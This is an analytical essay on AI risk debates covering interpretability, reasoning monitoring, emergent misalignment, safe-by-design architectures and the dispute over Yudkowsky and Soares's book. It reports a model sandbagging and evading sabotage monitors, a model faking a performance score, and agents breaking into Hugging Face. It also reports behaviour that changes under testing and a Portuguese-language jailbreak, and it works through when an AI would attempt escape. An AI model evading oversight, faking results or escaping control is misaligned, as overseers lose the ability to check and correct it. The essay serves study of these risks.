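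Over 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its aims, moving from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the hope of fully understanding models hadn't worked out, but that partial understanding could still help. Wiblin (2025) summarises this as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, which would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps. Taken literally, this would miss about one concept in five, and a model that was hiding something might hide it there.

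*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, arguing that a real understanding of mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on. It cites progress in finding simpler circuits, including in networks trained to be sparse. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems.

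Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison to reach a gloomier conclusion. They think biologists understand cells better than AI researchers understand networks, even though researchers can read every number in a network and biologists can't read out the position of every atom in a cell. They concede that biology is older and far better funded, and guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable. Interpretability may have progressed slowly because the field is so small, so its record is weak evidence that the problem is intractable.

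### Written reasoning as a window

Developers also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This text is much easier to read than a network's activity, and it often contains the actual plan. But the reasoning a model writes can differ from the computation it performs. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier Anthropic work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually did so. They compare this to the way people make up explanations for their own choices.

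In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

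OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and points out that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed it to evade the monitors. It also judges Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to catch. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

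A design change could leave even less of a model's reasoning in readable text. Press reports say that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead an industry-wide standard on keeping written reasoning readable. If the experts are right, future systems will be opaque partly because of a design that developers choose for efficiency, and an agreement among companies could prevent this.

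### A character that nobody chose

Training can change a model's dispositions in unexpected ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant, asked for help, supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. When asked about subjects other than code, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazis. It gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

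In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The resulting model didn't show the wider change, although its training code was just as insecure. The original model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly write bad code. Before publication, the researchers asked outside experts to predict the results, and the experts did not anticipate the wider change.

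The 20% figure overstates how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the questions. The result also comes from a deliberate experiment, so it isn't evidence that normal training usually produces hostile models. But it shows that developers can know exactly what they trained a model on and still be badly wrong about the character it ends up with.

Interpretability helped to partly explain emergent misalignment, but only after someone had noticed it by asking the model questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that strongly influenced the effect. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse it.

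### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. His goal is a check, like a brain scan, that would probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He says tests of behaviour can't do this reliably, because asking a deceptive model about its intentions is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The same problem makes the risk hard to prove, so some people find the theoretical arguments compelling and others find them laughable.

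By his own dates, interpretability could come too late. In 2025 he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, while the brain scan would take five to ten years. If AI arrived that early, the gap would be at least three years. He suggests more research, transparency rules, and controls on chip exports to China. He thinks the export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but even the whole lead would not close the gap. Anthropic also set itself a faster goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

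Anthropic's researchers have since used the July 2026 method on material from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found the word "manipulation" in the model's internal activity as it faked a performance score. That is real progress since 2025, but the 2027 goal is still out of reach because, in Nanda's judgement, no technique reliably flags everything important. Capability is clearly ahead of these methods. Astra has become the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level of hacking ability, and its written reasoning has become harder to monitor.

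Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be. If progress doubled every year, it would get there in about six to twelve years, close to Amodei's estimate of five to ten. All these numbers are guesses, and Amodei's goal of a brain scan for models is probably more modest than theirs. But the two sides seem to disagree more about whether anything can hold capability back for that long, and whether reading a model's internals would be enough to make it safe, than about how far interpretability has to go.

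Not everyone agrees that safety requires winning the race. Trott lists anaesthesia among the things people understand less well than a toaster oven, yet doctors use it every day. Amodei's own footnotes mention economies and human brains as things people understand in principle but not in detail. On this view, developers should manage AI as medicine manages drugs, with trials, limited doses and careful monitoring. Unlike doctors, they can run exact copies of a model millions of times and undo a change that goes wrong.

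This is a good reply to the claim that opacity alone makes AI unmanageable. But medicine depends on conditions that AI doesn't always meet. Human bodies change little over decades, so a drug's record remains relevant, while a company may replace its model within months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also apparently behaved differently when it was being tested, which an anaesthetic doesn't do. Interpretability could help with that problem well before anyone can do a full brain scan of a model, because testers would only need to detect whether the model has recognised the test.

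## Whether systems designed for safety can compete

Instead of studying a finished network, developers could build a system whose structure makes it understandable or limits what it can do. People who cite the bitter lesson often expect such systems to lose. Their argument runs:

1. In the long run, designs that build in structure people can read will perform worse than general learners with more compute.
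2. Developers compete with one another, so they will choose whatever performs best.
3. So the systems that companies deploy will be opaque.

Sutton's essay supports only the claim about performance. People who cite it in arguments about risk add the claim that companies will deploy whatever performs best. The essay does not discuss safety, what customers would pay for a guarantee, or what a regulator could require. An airline can't fly the fastest aircraft if no authority has certified it, and a less capable AI system could likewise be the only one the law allows.

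Sutton's history also covers only one kind of structure. He warned researchers against building in their own ideas about space, objects or other agents. A rule that limits which files a program may open contains no theory of intelligence, so the defeat of chess programs that relied on hand-written knowledge is poor evidence that such a rule would make a system less competitive. The effect of structure on performance depends largely on where a design puts it.

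### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. He described comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop and test new ones. Each service could be a neural network that nobody can interpret, but people would divide the work among the services and decide what resources each one gets. Drexler thought the collection could match a general agent's abilities because together the services could do any task, including improving AI.

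The leading companies have instead put much of their effort into general agents, which fits the pessimistic argument. The proposal to divide work among many systems also has a weakness, because it makes them safer only if they stay separate. In the Hugging Face attack in July, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart took part together.

### A readable check on an opaque system

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also separate the system that solves a problem from the parts that keep it safe. They propose three such parts:

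- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI itself can remain uninterpretable. In a self-driving car, for example, neural networks could recognise objects and plan the route, while a monitor checks whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If they don't, a simpler backup controller takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules.

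The best argument that learned components can work inside a designed frame draws on chess. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a readable world model may be easier to make than a readable player. AlphaZero used the same division. Programmers wrote the rules and the search procedure, and training supplied the judgement of positions and moves. A designed frame is therefore compatible with Sutton's favourite examples.

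But chess has complete rules, and Sutton calls the complexity of the outside world endless. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. That shows only that such a model could exist in a network's weights, where people may be unable to check it. They accept that a readable model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate. They propose listing a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. But a stricter proof may force the system to refuse more actions that would be useful.

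Errors in the world model also add up. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. A system that the verifier has proved safe over *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If the error rate is one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed chance of finishing without an error is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the error rate must be about one in 100,000. Long autonomous tasks, which companies most want to sell, are therefore the hardest to guarantee.

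Dalrymple and colleagues claim that systems designed for safety could remain competitive, partly because developers could reuse the specifications and verification methods. By contrast, companies have to pay for safety tests again with each new model, which tempts them to test less thoroughly. The claim is most plausible for narrow products, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. It is much less certain for a general assistant, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything an assistant might do.

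### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building AI without goals. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The design would still rely heavily on neural networks but would restrict what they learn to do.

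Bengio and colleagues claim that a Scientist AI would become safer as well as more accurate with more compute, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute brings the system closer to it. If this is right, developers could make such a system safer by following the bitter lesson. But the guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite compute, and the claim doesn't establish how close an affordable training run would come.

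Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument for its safety:

1. Developers convert text into statements that record who claimed what. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as separating "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", so that the system explains human goals without adopting them.
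2. The predictor learns to estimate how probable each statement is, given its starting assumptions and all the recorded evidence.
3. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.
4. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Predictors that do this are rare among all possible ones, and training doesn't push towards them.

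A guardrail then compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the probability of harm is 3% if it answers and 1% if it stays silent. Answering makes the odds of harm about three times higher (3 to 97 instead of 1 to 99), and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.1. If the developers had set the limit on this logarithm at 1, the system would withhold its answer.

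The proof depends on assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are. It doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or compute. Bengio and colleagues state what converting the text must achieve but give no finished algorithm, and they treat competitive accuracy as a separate question with its own assumptions.

A Scientist AI has a commercial disadvantage as a replacement for agents, since many customers want a system that acts. The 2025 paper says competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems. It also concedes that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal.

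Bengio's system could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents without outcompeting them, but it would have to be nearly as capable as they are. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, and that he hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. If checking an action takes as much compute as proposing it, the guardrail doubles the cost of running the agent, which a company might well accept. Averaging over several sampled explanations for each prediction, as the design allows, would cost more.

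BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero received 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. That is less than the roughly 500 million US dollars that one of today's largest training runs costs. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing from the chip maker Nvidia. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the claim that the design can compete can't be checked against a measured cost.

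### Networks with most connections removed

Researchers have measured the trade-offs of making a language model's network easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI and forced most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

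Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each one, they removed parts of the network until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and a later layer copies the kind to the end of the text.

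For another task, Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to predict a failure. The model decided how to close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

However, sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute, both to train and to run, than dense models of comparable capability. One way to interpret this penalty is as a delay. If two developers have the same budget and one builds sparse models, that developer falls behind by

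lag = log(extra compute factor) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag at 100 times the compute | Lag at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (compute alone) | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 15-fold (methods also improve 3-fold) | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold (methods also improve 10-fold) | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

The calculation assumes that the penalty stays the same as models grow and that sparse models benefit equally from better methods. Even the shortest lag would be a major commercial disadvantage at the current pace of progress.

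The true lag could be longer. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Better engineering could reduce the penalty, but they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Their results are the strongest measured support for the argument that readable designs will lose.

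*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) strengthens the evidence that people can understand these networks. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models, but this doesn't reduce the compute that sparse models need.

Sparse models may be more useful for inspecting other models than as products. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. They suggest doing the same for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. A company could then sell the dense model and inspect it with the sparse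 one, although the results so far come from two simple tasks in a small model.

### Whether accuracy has to suffer

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful variables. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that some American courts use.

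Rudin's result is good evidence for problems of this kind, and it matters for courts and hospitals. But someone has already reduced the defendant's history to an age and a count of offences, whereas a language model gets raw text and has to learn which patterns matter. The penalty for sparse networks shows that Rudin's result doesn't carry over automatically to language models.

Concept-based models try to combine interpretability with the accuracy of ordinary networks. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues trained a network to identify features that people had named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the species from those features alone. The network did about as well as an ordinary one on knee X-rays and somewhat worse on birds. A user could also correct a feature and see the prediction change. However, the method creates extra work for the people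 who must label the features. The part of the network that recognises them remains opaque, and a feature's score may carry information that its name doesn't suggest, because training rewards whatever improves the prediction.

Guide Labs, a start-up, has tried a related approach at a larger scale. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that makes its predictions largely through concepts people can inspect. The company says it performs comparably to models trained on two to seven times as much text. If independent tests support that figure, using readable concepts reduces efficiency far less than using sparse weights. But readable concepts also reveal less, because knowing which concepts led to a word doesn't show how the model arrived at those concepts. An 8-billion-parameter model is also far less capable than the leading systems.

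### Cheaper formal work

Hand-built structure may also have lost in the past because it took so much human labor. Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, makes this argument about formal semantics, which translates sentences into logical statements that a program can reason with. He accepts Sutton's history but attributes the losses to the cost of linguists, who had to write every rule and dictionary entry. Language models can now draft these for people to correct.

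In Coppola's system, a language model resolves ambiguities, such as whether "with the telescope" describes the seeing or the person seen. A fixed grammar then turns the sentence into logic, and another program draws conclusions from it. From the rule that men are mortal and the fact that Zeus is not mortal, the program infers that Zeus is probably not a man, and it can show the steps. The grammar was necessary because a language model analysing sentences directly linked only 12.4% of words to the right word in the sentence.

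The system translated all 33 test sentences correctly and passed all 44 reasoning tests. But the sentences' ambiguities had been resolved beforehand, and Coppola developed the tests by running cases and fixing the system when they failed, so the perfect scores don't show how much ordinary language the system can handle. The system also relies on an opaque model to interpret each sentence, and an error at that step could lead to a valid proof of a wrong conclusion.

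The evidence from verified software and mathematics is better. Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification, and in 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that verifying even simple properties took highly specialised work. They expected AI to do much of that work, for example by translating old programs into a safer programming language and proving that the new versions behave the same way. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can catch its errors. The Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release suggest that Dalrymple and colleagues' forecast was reasonable.

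Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove. An old program supplies a fairly exact specification for its replacement, and a mathematical conjecture is already exact, but "don't harm anyone" is not. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it. AI can suggest specifications and look for cases where they fail, but people still have to decide which one they want.

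### Rules that change what competes

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky systems to prove that the systems are safe before using them, as makers of aircraft and medical devices must. Under such a rule, an opaque system that can't meet the standard couldn't compete, even if it performed better. But the rule wouldn't supply the science needed to meet the standard. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that failures became rare after engineers understood bridges better. A law demanding modern guarantees in 1870 would mostly have stopped people building bridges. Requiring proof of safety for general AI agents would currently have much the same effect as a ban.

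Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, is less drastic. Suppose a safer design costs $200 million a year more than an opaque one, which has a 2% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $400 million a year, so a company liable for all of it would choose the safer design. But if the company could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill would be $100 million a year, and the opaque design would be cheaper. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance or limits what companies may deploy.

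The pauses of 2026 and OpenAI's shelved release don't support the idea that performance decides everything. But the looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra suggests that competition still strongly influences developers.

A national rule would also leave foreign developers free to use the better-performing design. Bengio and colleagues think that global coordination is the only way out of this race and that it would be easier if a safer kind of AI offered most of the same benefits. Safety by design could help with enforcement too. Dalrymple and colleagues compare proof certificates to the inspections that helped make nuclear treaties possible, because rival countries could check a certificate without trusting the developer who supplied it.

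## Whether imminence and opacity can rest on the same evidence

Imminence and opacity are compatible, and a single event can be evidence for both. GPT-3 was a much larger version of a familiar kind of model and far more capable, but nobody could say which internal computations made it so. It is harder to combine imminence with the further claim that studying today's systems won't help developers make the dangerous one safe. A forecast of an early date depends on future systems continuing today's trends, while the further claim depends on their differing sharply from today's systems.

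The result is a dilemma:

1. Suppose that scaling up present methods is enough to produce dangerous AI. The growth of compute then gives a rough date, but the dangerous system will be a larger relative of systems that researchers can already study, test and correct.
2. Suppose instead that dangerous AI takes a new idea. The system may then be unlike anything researchers have studied, but trends in present systems are a poor guide to when someone will have the idea.

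Someone who takes the date from the first case and the strangeness from the second will overestimate the risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely. If scaling is enough, dangerous AI will certainly arrive within five years, and there is a 30% chance that today's safety methods will fail on it. If it takes a new idea, there is a 30% chance that someone will have the idea within five years, and an 80% chance that the methods will then fail. The chance that dangerous AI arrives within five years and the methods fail is

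0.5 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.27.

Combining the certain arrival in the first case with the 80% failure rate in the second gives 80%, about three times as much.

Danger could still come soon in the second case. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope describes Yudkowsky as apparently believing that present methods were too unreliable to contribute much to the economy, but that heavy investment in AI might lead researchers to stumble on something that worked very well and ended the world soon afterwards. This view is coherent, but its evidence for imminence is the amount of research rather than the scaling curves, and nobody knows how much research an undiscovered idea will take.

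### Same method, different behaviour

The first case is less comforting than it looks, because two systems built by the same method may behave differently if only one of them is strong enough to resist correction. Imagine an AI with aims that its developers would want to remove. It gains *G* if it escapes their control and loses *L* if they catch it, and its chance of success is *p*. Trying to escape is worthwhile only if

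*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If *G* is ten times *L*, the AI should try to escape once *p* passes 1/11, or about 9%. A model with a 1% chance of success would behave well, and so would its successor with a 5% chance. The next model, with the same aims and a 15% chance, would try to escape. Ability grew smoothly across the three models, but the good behaviour of the first two was no evidence about the third.

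*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a MIRI researcher's reply to Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point without the arithmetic. An AI that clearly can't take over the world might never think about doing so, because thinking about it wouldn't help it get anything it wants. The first model to put a lot of effort into scheming might therefore be the first one that is really dangerous. The researcher adds that it might not be, and considers the question hard.

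The calculation assumes that the AI already has aims worth protecting and can judge its chances, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. It also doesn't describe every system that misbehaves, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't wait until they could get away with it. Some dangerous tendencies appear while people can still respond, though others may stay hidden.

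### Collier's two objections

Collier thinks the dilemma applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She writes that by far the most compelling reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps improving. Yet she reads them as saying that future systems will be so different that research on present ones is useless. She concludes that they use facts about current AI when these help their case and rely on pure reasoning when they don't.

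Her other objection is about opacity. The book argues that because developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, we should expect the systems to have strange values that nobody can control. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to build AI by hand. According to Collier, he argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly and extremely as it rapidly improved itself. If so, it doesn't matter how developers made the earlier, weaker systems, and "grown, not crafted" can't be what supports the conclusion.

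This shows that Yudkowsky didn't need opacity to reach his conclusion, but opacity could still be a separate argument for it. A reader who rejects the older argument may accept the newer one. *Contra Collier on IABIED* also disputes her account of the history. It says the older worry was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a procedure that would arrive at them. In its view, growing an AI adds a second problem, because developers who did know the right values still couldn't write them into the network.

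Collier also argues that the predictable scaling of recent years fits badly with a sudden leap from below human level to far above it. She reports Yudkowsky's reply that his arguments for the danger don't depend on such a leap, though he has expected one. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he mainly expected the economy to grow about 5% a year until everybody falls over dead within seconds.

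*Contra Collier on IABIED* defends that answer by pointing out that the book's fictional takeover deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has control. It adds that smooth progress can also be fast, and that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* arrived at an intelligence explosion by extending current trends. It also argues that research on present systems is relevant but insufficient. It compares the situation to detecting an asteroid late, when engineers already have spacecraft and useful experience but get only one attempt, because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible.

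No rehearsal is the same as the real attempt, as the asteroid comparison implies, but the chance of hitting the asteroid depends on how much the engineers learned from earlier flights. Having only one attempt makes failure much worse but not much more likely, so the comparison is a better argument for great caution than for near-certain doom.

In the comments, Collier accepted that she had been wrong to treat an intelligence explosion as essential to the book. She still thinks the book's story requires a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. In the story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think overnight for sixteen hours, and it finds a way around its training. She asks why lessons from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if its abilities are only stronger versions of theirs.

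One commenter answered with an example from the book. In 2022, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. In the story, Sable likewise begins to think in terms that its alarms weren't trained to recognise. This is a good reply, because a safeguard can fail this way without any leap in ability. But developers learned about the problem from present systems and can now test refusals in many languages, which is the kind of learning Collier has in mind.

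By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than the review suggests. Collier said she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, and that gradual progress means only that people might be fine. The MIRI researcher agreed that the book doesn't prove that everyone will certainly die.

### Human text and direct training

Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5% in 2023, mostly accepts the first case. He listed eleven approaches that researchers had tried to improve performance, including networks that edit their own weights and simulated evolution of network designs. Most didn't work very well, so he expected the current approach to continue. He also argued that when a new method does work, existing alignment methods usually work with it. Developers could, for example, use human ratings to train a network whose design came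 from simulated evolution. If he is right, the evidence that powerful AI may come soon is also evidence that today's safety work will still apply.

The looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra is a partial counterexample, because it extends an existing kind of model but may make written reasoning harder to monitor.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reach a similar position by disputing the claim that trained systems will be alien. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say at the start that critics accuse their work of risking the destruction of the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They examine six kinds of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list as signs of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattering users, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They reply that such behaviour is rare and that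 all of it, including Grok's imitation of a human dictator, reflects human faults, as one would expect from systems trained on human text.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that training doesn't produce the motives it rewards. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour. They think a person's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone raised where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

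Pope had made the same distinction in more detail. He compares the genome, which evolution shapes, to an AI's training code, and the connections between brain cells, which a person's experience shapes, to its weights. In his view, people like ice cream because eating it activates their built-in reward circuits, not because evolution trained them on gazelle meat and then released them into the modern world. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since modern systems often learn from reward functions that their developers don't know exactly.

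Finally, Barnett and colleagues deny that developers get only one try. Companies made models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend time in the wide range between powerless systems and ones that can easily take over the world, where people can correct its faults. Microsoft, for example, is in that range because it would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity.

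### What the critics' arguments leave standing

Yudkowsky and Soares had answered part of this in the book's online supplement. Barnett and colleagues quote them as saying that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly motives, because developers trained it repeatedly until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues respond that one could raise the same doubt about anybody. For example, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

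Their comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody selected the colleague for appearing harmless. There is also some evidence of a gap between how models appear and what drives them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in the staged blackmail test seems to have depended partly on its recognising that the scenario was fake. But models also behave acceptably in millions of ordinary conversations that no developer staged, which is much better evidence than anything they claim about themselves.

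Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradually improving AIs to young dragons that people try to enslave. They argue that the dragons will roast their masters once mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows whether slow growth would make a dragon easier to tame. The analogy assumes that the young dragons' hostility survives every correction, which is the point in dispute.

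Whether the faults are human or alien may matter less than either side suggests. One commenter on the essay noted that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be a disaster. A system trained on human text could be dangerous for the same reasons that powerful people are. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point response to the essay, questions whether the faults are so human. It cites a comment about GPT-4o developing a persona obsessed with spirals and telling users to post messages about it on Reddit.

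In the fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a pessimist argues that an AI is not the character it plays, just as a model that predicts the conversation in a bar doesn't become drunk. An optimist asks why the same reasoning wouldn't also imply, falsely, that a model predicting the results of modular arithmetic isn't doing arithmetic. The question is fair, because the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned to predict such results by computing them. Training on text can therefore give a model real abilities, but whether it also gives a model the writer's motives is a separate question.

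Another commenter disputes that gradient descent gives developers fine control. It changes every weight, but developers choose only the data, a fairly simple loss function and a rule for updating the weights. That commenter thinks the function and the rule would easily fit into DNA. A commenter on Pope's essay adds that once an AI learns from new experience in the world, developers, like evolution, will have chosen the reward mechanism but not each reward.

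The insecure-code experiment supports this reply. Outside experts failed to predict its effect on the model's character, though a little further training could reverse that effect. Developers seem to influence a model's character strongly but predict the results of that influence poorly.

### Four cases

The risk argument changes depending on whether scaling is enough and whether understanding keeps up with capability.

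| Case | Timing | Risk argument that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough and understanding keeps pace | Possibly soon, with rough dates from trends | People misuse AI, or companies see a danger in a model and deploy it anyway |
| Scaling is enough and understanding falls behind | Possibly soon, with rough dates from trends | The full argument, in which opaque systems arrive soon, but developers can practise on similar systems first |
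| A new idea is needed and understanding keeps pace | Unknown | Someone finds the idea suddenly, and tools made for older systems don't work on the new one |
| A new idea is needed and understanding falls behind | Unknown | An opaque and unfamiliar system arrives with little warning, but nobody can use scaling curves to say that it will be soon |

Only the second case supports both imminence and opacity with the same evidence. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each new generation of models is usually much more complex than the last, so it's hard to see interpretability catching up at its current pace.

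Pope and Barnett and colleagues don't dispute that models are hard to read, but they think developers can make AI safe without understanding the network's internals, by choosing the data, rewarding good behaviour and correcting mistakes. So their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares falls within the second case. It is about whether a disposition that training produced in weaker systems would persist in one that could resist correction, and scaling curves can't settle that question.

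The second case is also compatible with a wide range of risk levels. In the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commenter, apparently the philosopher Will MacAskill, a critic of the book, denies believing that everything will be fine if AI's capability trends don't change. He adds that a 10% chance of ruin is a different claim from the book's. If developers can practise on similar systems but may still get the decisive one wrong, the argument supports a serious chance of disaster. To show that disaster is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to think the practice will fail.
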